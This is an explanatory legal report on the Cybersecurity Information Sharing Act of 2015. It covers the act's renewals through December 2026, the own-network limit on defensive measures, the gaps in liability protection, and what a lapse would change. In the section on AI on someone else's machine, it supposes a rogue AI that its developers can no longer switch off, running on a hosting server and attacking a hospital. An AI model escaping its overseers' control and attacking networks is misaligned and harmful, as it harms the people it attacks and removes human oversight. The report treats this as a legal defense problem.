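# What the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies do in their own defense, and whether it is enough against a rogue AI on other people's machines

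## What is the 2015 act, and is it still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a US federal law that lets companies watch their own computer networks for attacks, defend them, and share information about threats with each other and the government. Taking part is voluntary. The law is in Title 6 of the US Code, at sections 1501 to 1510. Congress has moved its expiry date three times. On December 8, 2026, it was still in force but due to expire in three days.

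Lawyers and reporters usually call the act "CISA 2015", which causes confusion with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of the Department of Homeland Security. The act did not create the agency, which took that name in 2018. In *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015*, Michael Daniel (2025) complained that some members of Congress carry their grievances against the agency over to the act. Daniel has a stake in the law because he heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit through which about 35 security companies trade threat data. But the confusion he describes has shaped the act's recent history.

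### The problem Congress meant to solve

To defend a network, a company has to inspect its traffic, much of which is other people's messages and files. Federal wiretap law restricts the interception of communications, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a service provider may disclose from the messages it keeps. Sharing details of attacks with competitors also raised antitrust concerns, because competitors can get into legal trouble for exchanging information.

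Before 2015, company lawyers often advised against sharing information because of the legal risk. Daniel found this caution in almost every sector, from internet and cloud providers to banks, energy companies and health care, though he concedes that some of it may have rested more on perception than on real legal danger. Companies also had other reasons not to share. The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for Congress, listed several in its November 2015 comparison of the bills, *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*. Companies feared that others would misuse their trade secrets and worried about what the government might do with the information. Some also complained that agencies gave them little in return, especially when the material was classified.

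The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its report *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2015), said "the specter of litigation" discouraged companies from monitoring and sharing. It cited destructive attacks on the Las Vegas Sands casino company and Sony Pictures, and others that shut bank customers out of online services. The committee wanted companies to pass technical warnings from machine to machine, fast enough to keep pace with automated attacks.

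It is less clear whether the law overcame the reluctance. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2015 that the act might not change much. Daniel reports that more than half of the 70-odd information sharing and analysis organizations, which pool threat data for an industry or region, have formed since then. But President Barack Obama also issued an executive order promoting such organizations in 2015, and attacks were increasing anyway, so nobody can say how much of the growth the act produced.

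### What the act authorizes

The act gives these permissions to any "private entity", which includes companies, nonprofits and individuals. They apply to "information systems", a term broad enough to cover a single laptop, a cloud server or a whole corporate network.

A private entity may monitor its own systems by scanning them and collecting the data on them. It may monitor someone else's systems if that party authorizes it in writing. Either way, it must have a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting a system or its data from a cybersecurity threat or a security weakness. A cybersecurity threat is an action that uses or targets an information system and could lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The committee meant to exclude authorized activity with bad side effects, such as heavy bandwidth use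 that slows a network down. The definition also excludes actions that only violate a consumer service agreement.

The act also lets a private entity run defensive measures, which in brief are actions or tools that detect, prevent or mitigate a threat or weakness. The committee's examples range from a simple device that restricts access to a company's computers to sophisticated software that looks for unusual activity. A company may run such measures only on its own systems and on those of parties who consent in writing. Most of the difficulties with AI start from this rule, the own-network limit.

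Finally, companies may share defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the federal government. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a malware file, the address of a server an attacker uses to control infected machines, or a description of how an attacker tricks employees into giving access. The committee regarded its closed list of indicator types as a privacy safeguard because it limits sharing to attackers' techniques and tools. A company must also remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

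The act bars lawsuits over monitoring and sharing that follow its rules, but the committee wrote that this protection "does not extend to defensive measures".

### How automated indicator sharing works

The Department of Homeland Security puts the sharing rules into practice through a voluntary program, Automated Indicator Sharing. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), sets out the steps:

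1. A company or agency agrees in writing to take part and sets up a client server.
2. It connects that server to its own computer and security equipment.
3. Government agencies load indicators onto a central server. Some come from unclassified reports by regulated companies, and others from classified programs whose findings are not themselves secret.
4. The central server pushes the indicators out to the participants, machine to machine and in real time.

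Companies can also send indicators to the government, though government agencies supply most of them. The act can also protect sharing by slower methods, such as manual reports. A group of companies might use the program's technology to share information among themselves and have their industry's sharing organization pass it to the government.

Homeland Security became the main recipient of companies' reports through a compromise. Daniel recalls that the FBI wanted companies to be able to report to it directly with the same legal protection, but that Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance had made this politically impossible. Homeland Security therefore has to forward what it receives to other agencies without delay.

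This system carries only descriptions of threats and of ways to counter them. A bank that receives the address of a hostile server can block that address on its own network within moments, but the server keeps running until someone with authority over it turns it off.

### From bill to law

The House had passed an information sharing bill in each of the two previous Congresses, but the Senate had acted on neither. In 2015 the House passed H.R. 1560 on April 22, by 307 votes to 116, and H.R. 1731 on April 23, by 355 to 63, then combined them. In June, supporters of the Senate's version, S. 754, tried to attach it to the annual defense bill but lost the vote to end debate. The Senate passed S. 754 on October 27, after a breach at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, as Infosecurity Magazine recalled. The White House supported passage but expressed concern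 about the provisions on defensive measures. Congress then added an agreed text to a large spending bill, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016, which Obama signed on December 18, 2015.

The expiry date reflects how uneasy many people were about the new powers. Privacy groups feared that companies would give customers' personal information to the government, and that the government would use it widely. The House voted 313 to 110 to end H.R. 1560's provisions after seven years. The final law allowed nearly ten years, running until September 30, 2025 under the original U.S. Code section *Effective period* (2019).

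### Expiry and renewal

Congress did not renew the act before it expired on September 30, 2025, the day before a government shutdown took effect, according to the law firm Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025). The spending law that ended the shutdown revived the act on November 12, 2025, but only through January 30, 2026, and Congress did not extend it by that date either.

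The second lapse lasted a few days. On February 3, 2026, President Donald Trump signed a renewal that ran to September 30, 2026. The renewal was retroactive to the original expiry, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, which helps any company that had kept sharing data in the meantime. A stopgap spending measure then moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

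On December 8, 2026, House leaders released another stopgap bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), which would fund the government through March 19, 2027. The bill would also extend the act, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). Senators were still negotiating a larger year-end package that day. The act will lapse for a third time unless Congress passes one of these measures by the end of Friday, December 11.

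Accounts differ on how much the lapses hurt. Carrie Cordero and Morgan Peirce of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, write in *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) that sharing slowed in autumn 2025 but did not collapse. The security chief of the health sector's sharing organization saw companies become less willing to give information to the government. An executive at a software trade group said members were bringing in lawyers more often before they shared. Daniel told Roll Call in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty had possibly kept new organizations from starting. All of these people want the law renewed, and none gives a count of indicators shared before and after the lapses. Daniel's mild answer deserves some weight because a more alarming one would have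 helped his case more.

### Why Congress has not renewed it for longer

The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Paul told Roll Call that he would support one if Congress adopted his free speech amendment, which would bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict what people post. He is angry about the agency CISA's efforts under President Joe Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work had limited free speech.

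Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the act with the agency. Peters has a point, because the amendment would regulate the government's contacts with platforms and has little to do with how companies exchange threat data. But the act still gives Paul leverage, because others badly want it renewed.

Most others involved want a long extension. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would extend the act through fiscal 2035, one of which would make no other changes. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 for its own bill with the same end date, but the bill had not reached the House floor by October 2026. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal.

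On November 1, 2026, 35 business groups, including the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable, also asked the leaders of the armed services committees to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defense bill. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that only the House version of that bill has one. The deadlock may ease in January, when Democrats take over the Senate. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who co-sponsored Peters's first ten-year bill, to lead the committee in Paul's place.

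The business groups based much of their argument on AI. They wrote that advanced systems can find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", so defenders need to warn one another just as quickly. That is a good reason to protect sharing, but what a company may do after receiving a warning is a separate question.

### AI on someone else's machine

Congress wrote the act with human attackers in mind, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the text does not specifically address artificial intelligence. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they can no longer simply switch off. While such a system runs on its developer's own computers, the act's own-network limit does not stop the developer from acting against it.

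Suppose instead that a copy of the model is running on an unrelated hosting company's server and attacking a hospital's network from there. The developer may understand the model better than anyone, but it has no rights over the server. The hospital can block the traffic at the edge of its own network and report the server's address as a cyber threat indicator. The hosting company can shut the server down, if it learns of the problem and chooses to act. If the developer or the hospital broke into the server to stop the program, it would be hacking back, which means entering or damaging a computer outside one's own network, without its owner's permission, in response to an attack. The act does not authorize this, and it would probably be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against unauthorized access to computers. What can a company lawfully do about a harmful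 AI on a machine it does not own, and can it act soon enough to matter?

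## What counts as a defensive measure, and on whose systems may it run?

Two provisions of Title 6 generally limit a company to running defensive measures on its own network. Section 1503(b) permits a company to run defensive measures on certain systems. Section 650(9) defines a defensive measure, and excludes anything that seriously damages other people's machines or breaks into them. A measure must satisfy both provisions. A firewall rule does, while breaking into an attacker's server violates both. The harder cases are measures that run on a company's own network but have effects elsewhere, and measures on machines that one party owns and another rents.

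### The permission

The permission is in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. For a cybersecurity purpose, a private entity may operate a defensive measure on:

- its own information system, to protect its own rights or property;
- the system of another company, person or state or local government that consents in writing, to protect that party's rights or property;
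- a federal agency's system, if an authorized representative consents in writing, to protect the federal government's rights or property.

The permission applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides any statute that would forbid a measure it covers. A measure outside the permission remains subject to all other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

The same subsection also provides that it does not "limit otherwise lawful activity". The own-network limit therefore restricts only what the act authorizes, and a company that exceeds it does not violate the act itself. But the "notwithstanding" clause no longer protects that company, so it needs another legal basis, such as a contract or a court order.

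The requirement that a defensive measure have a "cybersecurity purpose" is loose. The *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2015), which the House and Senate committees that negotiated the final law published in the Congressional Record, says the term covers a broad range of protective activity, including monitoring a network to decide whether a defensive measure is needed. Both House bills also counted identifying the source of a threat as a cybersecurity purpose, but the Senate bill did not, as the Congressional Research Service noted in its comparison. The final law follows the Senate bill, so tracing an attacker qualifies only if it helps to protect a system, as it often will in practice.

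The requirement about whose rights the measure must protect is stricter. The U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1560* (2015), in the version that passed the House, would have let a company work on a consenting party's system to protect either party's rights. The final act mentions only the consenting party's rights. Suppose attackers are using a hosting company's server against a bank, and the host gives the bank written permission to clean the server. The House bill would have let the bank do this solely to protect itself, but under the act the measure has to protect the host. Cleaning the server will usually protect both, because few hosts want an intruder on their machines. But an AI developer that wanted only to keep a stray copy of its model from leaking its trade secrets would have trouble using this permission, even with the host's written consent.

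The written consent must also be specifically "for operation of such defensive measure". A client that has agreed to let a security firm watch its network has not, by that alone, agreed to let the firm delete things on it. There is no exception for emergencies, though the drafters knew how to write one. The bill that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported let state and local police get consent orally, and document it afterwards, when they urgently needed to use a shared indicator, but it had no similar provision for defensive measures.

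A company that receives a warning may still run defensive measures only on systems where it could already run them. Competitors may help one another, though, because the U.S. Code exempts from antitrust law any assistance with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat. One cloud provider could therefore send engineers to another without an antitrust problem.

### The definition and its four exclusions

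The definition of a defensive measure was originally paragraph (7) of the definitions in the U.S. Congress' *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2015). In December 2022 Congress gathered scattered cybersecurity terms into one section of the Homeland Security Act, and the definition is now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, at section 650(9). Congress called these changes technical corrections and provided that they do not alter any federal agency's powers. The Homeland Security Act does not expire with the 2015 act, so if the 2015 act lapses again, the definition should remain law even though the permission that depends on it would end.

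The first half of the definition is broad. A defensive measure is any "action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that detects, prevents or mitigates a "known or suspected" threat or vulnerability. A signature here is a pattern that identifies a piece of malware. Suspicion is enough, so a company does not have to prove that an attack is under way before it acts. The systems involved can include industrial equipment, such as the controllers that run a factory or a water plant.

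The other half of the definition excludes any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" a system, or the information on it, unless the company operating the measure owns the system or has the consent of an owner who is "authorized to provide consent".

These exclusions overlap, but each covers something the others might not. Wiping a disk destroys information. Flooding a server with traffic until it stops responding renders it unusable, even if every file survives. Logging in with a stolen password and looking around is unauthorized access, even if nothing changes. Substantial harm covers other damage that leaves the system working, such as corrupting part of a database.

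None of the exclusions depends on the company's motives. A measure that destroys someone else's data falls outside the definition even if the company was careful and had good reasons. A company may therefore learn only after using a measure that the measure did not meet the definition, and that the "notwithstanding" clause never covered it.

Section 1503(b) already confines measures to a company's own systems and those of consenting parties, so the unauthorized-access exclusion adds nothing when an employee simply logs in to a stranger's computer. The exclusion is needed to rule out a measure that the company applies to its own system but that breaks into someone else's, such as a file on its server that opens a back door on the computer of whoever steals it.

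### How the wording changed during 2015

Senators first used the word "countermeasures". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence replaced it with "defensive measures" when it marked up the bill, and the new term appeared in the section headings of the version it filed on March 17, 2015. One pending amendment still referred to "countermeasures" on the last day of Senate debate.

The new name did not settle the limits on these measures. During the year, Congress considered several, which differed in how far they let a measure's effects spread.

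| Version | What a measure could not do to the systems of others | Rule on side effects |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 1560 as introduced, March | Intentional or reckless use of a measure "designed or deployed" to destroy, make unusable in whole or part, substantially harm, or start a new process | Measure "applied and limited to" the company's own and authorized systems |
| H.R. 1560 as reported, April | Intentionally or recklessly destroy, make unusable or inaccessible in whole or part, substantially harm, or start a new process | Effects limited to the company's own and authorized systems |
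| H.R. 1560 as passed by the House, April | Destroy, make unusable or inaccessible in whole or part, or substantially harm | None |
| H.R. 1731 as reported, April | Destroy, make unusable, or substantially harm | None |
| S. 754 as reported, March | Destroy, make unusable, or substantially harm | None |
| S. 754 as passed by the Senate, October | Destroy, make unusable, give unauthorized access to, or substantially harm | None |
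| Final act, December | Same as the Senate-passed bill | None |

The House Intelligence Committee started from the strictest position on side effects. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Cyber Networks Act* (2015) confined a defensive measure to the company's own systems and those it was authorized to work on. The committee's April 2015 text made this plainer by confining the measure's *effects* to those systems, which would have left no room for spillover. It also kept a ban on starting any "new action, process, or procedure" on someone else's machine.

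Neither rule reached the House's final bill. Devin Nunes, the bill's sponsor, offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 1560, as Reported* (2015), which struck both. A likely reason is that ordinary network defense would have violated them constantly. When a firewall refuses a connection, the computer at the other end has to process the refusal and may try again, which arguably affects that computer and starts a new process.

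But the amendment also made the bill stricter in one way, by removing the words "intentional or reckless". Without those words, a company that destroyed a stranger's data through an honest mistake could no longer claim the bill's authority, and the same is true under the final act.

The Congressional Research Service reported that the White House supported both House bills that week but asked for additional safeguards on defensive measures. The bill from the other House committee, Homeland Security, had no better safeguards. Its definition, in *House Report 114-83* (2015), excluded measures that destroy a system, make it unusable or substantially harm it, as the Senate bill did at that stage. No version before the autumn explicitly excluded unauthorized access.

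That wording came from the bill the Senate passed on October 27. In that morning's debate, Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, who had reservations about the bill's privacy protections, credited the managers of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill with clarifying that the authority for defensive measures does not let anyone gain unauthorized access to another's network. Durbin called such measures "defensive 'hacking'", which suggests how some senators had understood the earlier text.

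The supporters of these bills had always denied that they were legalizing counterattacks. The House Intelligence Committee's section-by-section summary, *The Protecting Cyber Networks Act*, stated that the House bill did not authorize "hacking back" or any other operation on computers without their owner's consent. The Senate committee likewise ruled out measures "generally to be considered 'offensive' in nature". In 2015 Congress kept this position on hacking back and made the limit binding by moving it from the committees' explanations into the law itself.

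### How much harm may spill over

The Act omits the House's rule on side effects, so it permits some harm to outsiders. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recognized that measures on one network could affect others. It meant the authorization to cover a company's measures on its own systems as long as they did not substantially harm anyone else's, whether or not the company intended or foresaw the lesser harm.

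So a company may knowingly cause a little damage. Suppose junk traffic from thousands of addresses is overwhelming a retailer, and the retailer blocks whole ranges of addresses to stay online. It knows this will cut off some innocent businesses in those ranges from its ordering system. In the committee's view, the retailer stays within the act because those businesses' own systems work as before.

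The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought this was dangerous. CDT's *Cyber-Surveillance Bill Set to Move to Senate Floor* (July 2015) pointed out that the bill left "substantial" undefined and so let companies decide how much damage they could do. It said a measure might lawfully do less than substantial damage to another network or its data, slow that network or hinder access to its data, or disable a physical device attached to it without substantially harming any information or information system. CDT argued that because the permission overrides other law, the bill gave "a green light to conduct that would otherwise constitute hacking".

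The final text resolves the most serious part of this objection. It excludes unauthorized access whether or not the access does any harm, so a company cannot justify an intrusion by showing that it left everything as it was. The worry about physical devices is also less serious, at least for industrial equipment, because the U.S. Code's definition of information systems includes industrial control systems. Disabling a plant's controllers would therefore render an information system unusable. A simpler device, such as a motor that a controller switches on and off, is less clearly protected.

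Congress never defined "substantially". How much slowing is too much probably depends on whose system is slowed. An hour's delay might be a nuisance for a games website but a serious harm for a hospital, and the company causing the delay may not know whose system it is affecting. The wording that passed the House, which ruled out making a system even partly inaccessible, would have removed much of this uncertainty, but the negotiators chose the Senate's looser wording.

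The joint statement in the Congressional Record lists violations of the CFAA as an example of actions that would substantially harm another company's systems. If a court followed that, any damage serious enough to violate the CFAA would count as substantial, and the gap CDT feared would mostly close. Congress gave the statement the same standing as a conference committee's report, which courts commonly consult to interpret a law. But the act permits defensive measures notwithstanding other law, so using the CFAA to decide where that permission ends is somewhat circular. CDT was right that the line is unclear, and a cautious company would stay well short of it, especially since the act does not protect companies from lawsuits over defensive measures.

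The joint statement also goes further than the statute in that it excludes running computer code on another entity's systems, with hacking back as its example. The exclusions in section 650(9) do not mention code. The House's abandoned ban on starting new processes would have covered it, so the negotiators in effect restored as commentary what Nunes had removed from the text. This usually makes no difference, because running a program on someone's computer without permission normally requires unauthorized access first. It could matter for code in a stolen file that runs on the thief's computer, a method companies have considered for tracking attackers.

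### Owned, rented and borrowed machines

Many companies run their software on computers that belong to a cloud provider. Section 1503(b) permits measures on an information system "of" the company, which could easily include a rented one, but the exclusions protect any system "not owned by" the company or a consenting party.

Read literally, the exclusion would cover a business that wiped an infected server it rented from a cloud provider, because it would be destroying information on a system it did not own. The House, at least, chose the word "owned" deliberately. In March 2015 the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 1560* (2015) replaced "belonging to" with "owned by", without giving a reason. The Senate committee's bill and H.R. 1731 both used "belonging to" when their committees reported them, which is slightly more favorable to tenants. The Congressional Research Service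 paraphrased the Senate-passed exclusion as covering systems "not operated by" the company. That wording would have favored tenants most, but it comes from a summary and has no legal force.

There are several ways around the problem. The act borrows its definition of an information system from another federal statute, where the term means a set of resources organized for handling information, so a system need not be a piece of hardware. A virtual server, which is software that imitates a computer and shares a physical machine with others, could be such a set. On that view the customer owns the virtual server, or at least its contents, while the provider owns the physical machine. The provider's contract may also amount to written consent, since cloud customers routinely have the right to delete what they have rented. Deleting it would also be lawful without the act, which does not limit otherwise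 lawful activity.

The ambiguity is therefore mostly harmless for the tenant but more troublesome for the provider. If a virtual server belongs to the customer, a provider that shuts it down may be rendering a system it does not own unusable, and would need to find the customer's consent in their contract. If the server belongs to whoever owns the hardware, the provider can act on its own authority. The act does not settle which reading is right. This matters for a rogue AI in a rented virtual server because the provider may be the only party both able and willing to turn it off.

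### Who is authorized to consent

The exclusions do not apply to the system of an owner who "is authorized to provide consent and has provided consent", but the act does not explain who has that authority. For federal systems, section 1503(b) requires the consent of an authorized representative. For private companies, it requires only the written consent of the "entity". A chief executive's signature would surely be enough, but a night-shift technician's might not be, and the technician may be the only person on duty when an attack begins.

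It is harder to tell whose consent is needed when a machine has several claimants. A data center's landlord, the cloud company that owns the servers, a reseller, the business renting from the reseller and the contractor managing that business's software may all have some control over the same system. The House Intelligence Committee assumed in its summary that the owner was the one to ask. The final wording seems to require someone who is both the owner and entitled to consent. But an owner may have signed away the right to interfere with a tenant's data, and the tenant who controls that data does not own the machine.

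A security firm can deal with this by collecting signatures from both and having its clients settle the question in their contracts before an incident. Such advance consent appears to satisfy the act if it describes the measures well enough. Consent is much harder to get from strangers during an incident, because a company that finds an attack coming from an unfamiliar server may not know who owns the server or who has authority to sign.

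### Four ordinary cases

A company that sets its firewall to refuse all traffic from an internet address used in attacks is clearly taking a defensive measure. It is acting on its own system to protect its own property, and a shared warning about the address gives it at least a suspected threat. The server at that address remains as usable as before, except that it can't reach this company. If unrelated websites share the address, the company's employees lose access to them too, but this does no substantial harm to the websites' systems. The question would be closer if a large internet provider blocked the address for millions of customers, because a website that almost nobody can reach is arguably unusable.

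**Redirecting malicious traffic on one's own name server.** A name server translates a domain name into the numerical address that computers use to find each other. Malware on an office laptop often looks up a domain name to find its controller. In a technique called sinkholing, the company sets its own name server to answer that lookup with the address of a harmless machine, so that the laptop reports to the company's security staff instead of the attacker. The joint statement in the Congressional Record mentions sinkholing, along with email filtering, as a method agencies should build on to block malicious traffic on federal networks. It passes the test for private companies too, because it changes the company's own name server and leaves the attacker's server untouched. The company would go too far if its harmless machine replied to someone else's infected computer, such as a visitor's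 laptop, with a command that altered the software on it, because the company would then be running code on a system whose owner had not consented.

**Cleaning a consenting client's server.** A security firm finds malware on a client's server, takes the server offline and deletes the infected files. This makes the server temporarily unusable and destroys information on it, but the exclusions do not apply because the owner has consented. The consent must be in writing and cover removal as well as monitoring, and the work must protect the client. If the client rents the server, the firm should check that the cloud provider's terms allow the work. If the malware is receiving orders from a machine at another company, the client's consent does not cover that machine, but the firm can warn its owner and offer to help.

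**Deleting stolen files on a stranger's server.** A company discovers that thieves have stored its customer records on a stranger's server. It guesses the password, logs in and deletes the files. Section 1503(b) does not permit this, because the server belongs to neither the company nor a consenting party, and logging in was unauthorized access whoever owned the files. The company might argue that it destroyed only its own information. The wording of section 650(9) leaves a little room for that argument, since "not owned by" could describe the information instead of the system that holds it, but owning the records would not authorize the login. The server's owner may also be another victim, unaware that thieves are using the machine.

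The company is much better off if it can find the server's owner, who can delete the files or invite the company in to do it. Section 1503(b) still fits imperfectly, because it covers work that protects the server's owner, and deleting the files mainly protects the company and its customers. But with a valid invitation the company is no longer breaking in, and the act does not restrict otherwise lawful activity.

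## What protection does a company get, and what does it risk outside its own network?

The act bars lawsuits only over monitoring and sharing, so a company may be sued over a defensive measure that goes wrong, even one confined to its own network. If the company accesses someone else's computer without permission, it also risks prosecution.

### The gap in section 1505

Section 1505 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Protection from liability* (2024), requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a private entity for monitoring a system, or for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, if the entity followed the act's rules. For most electronic reports to the government, those rules require using the Department of Homeland Security's system. The section does not cover running a defensive measure.

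The law can therefore protect a company for sharing a piece of software but not for using it. Suppose a bank writes a script that disconnects any computer showing signs of infection, then shares it with a hospital. The hospital runs the script, which disconnects a working patient monitor. Section 1505 protects the bank for sharing the script, but an injured patient can sue the hospital for running it.

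Congress deliberately left out liability protection for the use of defensive measures. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that the bill's liability section "does not provide protections from liability arising out of" a company's use of them. The committee wanted to keep "the status quo" because such measures could have a significant effect on networks or in physical space. It said it took no view on whether companies should use them.

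The final law sharpened the difference between monitoring and defensive measures. The committee's bill would have let suits over gross negligence or willful misconduct go ahead, but section 1505 has no such exception. A company can therefore have a suit over careless monitoring dismissed if it followed the act's rules, but it has to defend itself if a defensive measure causes an accident, even if it was careful.

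Section 1505 of the act protects companies from liability for monitoring and sharing, but not for using defensive measures. Summaries of the act often miss this distinction. WilmerHale's *Congress Enacts Major Cybersecurity Legislation*, a law firm's alert from 2015, extends the protection to defensive measures in a heading and a footnote, though the text under the heading correctly limits it to monitoring and sharing. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 brief includes "implementing protective actions" among the protected activities. A coalition of business associations suggested much the same in a statement printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *In Defense of Defensive Measures* (2025), the record of a hearing on renewing the act. The renewal in early 2026 changed only the expiry date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized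 Through September 2026*.

### What a company can still argue

A company sued over a measure on its own network has defenses. If a plaintiff claims that an email filter broke the federal wiretap law, the company can cite the "notwithstanding" clause and argue that Congress authorized the filter. Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the act also overrides any state law that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an authorized activity, so a state could not ban the filter.

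It is less clear whether these clauses defeat an ordinary negligence claim. A state's general duty of reasonable care does not single out defensive measures, though a large damages award for running one would arguably restrict its use. The act's structure weakens the company's argument. Monitoring and sharing have the same "notwithstanding" language, and if that language ended every lawsuit, Congress would not have needed to protect them separately in section 1505. A court would probably accept the permission as a defense to a claim that a measure was illegal, but not to a claim that the company ran it carelessly.

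The act also leaves contracts and terms of service in force. If a cloud company has promised a customer 99.9% uptime and its defensive measure takes the customer offline for a day, the customer can still claim whatever the contract provides. A security firm can also use a contract to cap what a client may recover, and section 1505 preserves any other defense the law already offers.

A lawsuit over a defensive measure can cost a company more than one over monitoring or sharing. Section 1505 is meant to end a suit over monitoring or sharing at the start. A company relying on the permission for defensive measures may first have to hand over its records and argue about whether it substantially harmed the plaintiff's system, because the permission does not apply if it did.

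### Helping competitors and ignoring warnings

A separate antitrust exemption, in section 1503(e) of the U.S. Code, lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures and give each other hands-on help, provided that they do so for a cybersecurity purpose. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and swapping customer lists remain illegal.

Two cloud providers would take a risk if they agreed never to do business with a particular customer again, because the agreement might look like a boycott. The exemption covers only antitrust law, so if an engineer damages a competitor's server while helping, the competitor's customers could still sue both companies for negligence.

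Companies may also decline to help. The act does not require them to share information, or to pass on or act on a warning they receive. It also does not make them liable for staying out of its voluntary programs. A hosting company that learns of a rogue AI on one of its servers and does nothing has not violated the act.

A company that ignores a warning may still breach duties under a contract, a regulation or ordinary negligence law, which the act does not cancel. The AI's victims could also use the warning as evidence against the company in a lawsuit. But under the 2015 act itself, a company takes on more legal risk by running a defensive measure than by ignoring a warning.

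### What a lapse changes

If the act expires on December 11, 2026, the effect will depend on what a company is doing.

Monitoring would lose the most legal certainty without the act. *The Problems CISA Solves* (Hennessey, 2015) explains that before the act, companies could not be sure their monitoring fitted an exception to federal wiretap law. One exception covers interception with the consent of a party to the communication, but federal judges in California had refused to treat Facebook's and Google's long user agreements as consent to scanning messages for advertising. Another lets communications providers intercept communications to protect their own rights and property, but many companies that need to monitor their networks are not communications providers.

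Hennessey argued that outside security firms were in a worse position because they depended on their clients to obtain valid consent. Twelve states also required everyone in a conversation to consent, and California's supreme court had applied that state's rule to a call that a firm recorded in Georgia. The act overrides these consent rules for cybersecurity monitoring, but they would apply again if it lapsed. Companies monitored their networks before 2015, so a lapse would not immediately make the practice illegal, but their lawyers would have to rely on the old exceptions again.

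Without the act, sharing would remain lawful but lose its special protections, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* explained after the act first expired. The firm advised companies to document their reasons for sharing and revisit their agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) told companies to examine their sharing relationships immediately and noted that the act had become more important as state privacy laws and class actions multiplied.

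The antitrust exemption would also end, though this may matter less than companies fear. In 2014, before the act passed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission jointly said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

If the act lapsed, companies would lose less protection for defensive measures, because section 1505 never covered them. A company doesn't need federal permission to block an address at its own firewall. But it would lose the "notwithstanding" clause and the override of state law, which matter most for tools that read the contents of messages as they filter them. The Congressional Research Service's warning that the market for selling security services to other companies "may collapse" without the act's authorizations seems exaggerated. Security firms sold these services before 2015, their clients' contracts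 give them permission to work, and the market survived the act's lapse in autumn 2025.

If the act lapses, section 1510(b) keeps it in force for authorized actions that companies took before it expired, and for the information they obtained that way. A company that shared an indicator on December 10 would keep its protection. If it shared another on December 14, after a lapse, the act would protect that sharing only if Congress made the next renewal retroactive, as it did in February 2026.

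### What companies told Congress they rely on

The House hearing, titled "In Defense of Defensive Measures", took place in May 2025, four months before the act first expired. Despite the title, the four witnesses talked almost entirely about information sharing.

Karl Schimmeck, the security chief of the bank Northern Trust, spoke for the securities industry and told the subcommittee, "We are not asking for new authorities." He valued the act's protection from civil suits, antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement based on what a company shares, and its rule that sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. He wrote afterwards that the antitrust exemption spares companies a lengthy legal review before they warn one another about threats, such as one that comes through a vendor they all use.

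Diane Rinaldo, who worked on the act as a House Intelligence Committee aide, said that if it lapsed, the decision to share would move from the security chief to the general counsel, which would slow everything down. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, expected a lapse to discourage sharing immediately but conceded that sharing would not stop. Schimmeck thought only big firms would be willing to take the risk.

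In the hearing record, the security chief of a sporting goods chain described receiving a list of more than 600 email addresses that North Korean operatives were using to apply for remote jobs. The chain's staff loaded the list into their security tools and by the next day had found three matches among job applicants, one of whom was about to receive an offer. The act handles this sort of case well because the warning came through a sharing group and the company could respond entirely on its own systems.

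Katherine Kuehn of the National Technology Security Coalition, which represents security executives, called the antitrust exemption "critically important" but underused. Competitors had relied on it to exchange ways of detecting attacks on Log4j, widely used software with a serious flaw. She thought such cases were rare because company lawyers found the exemption's wording narrow and unfamiliar.

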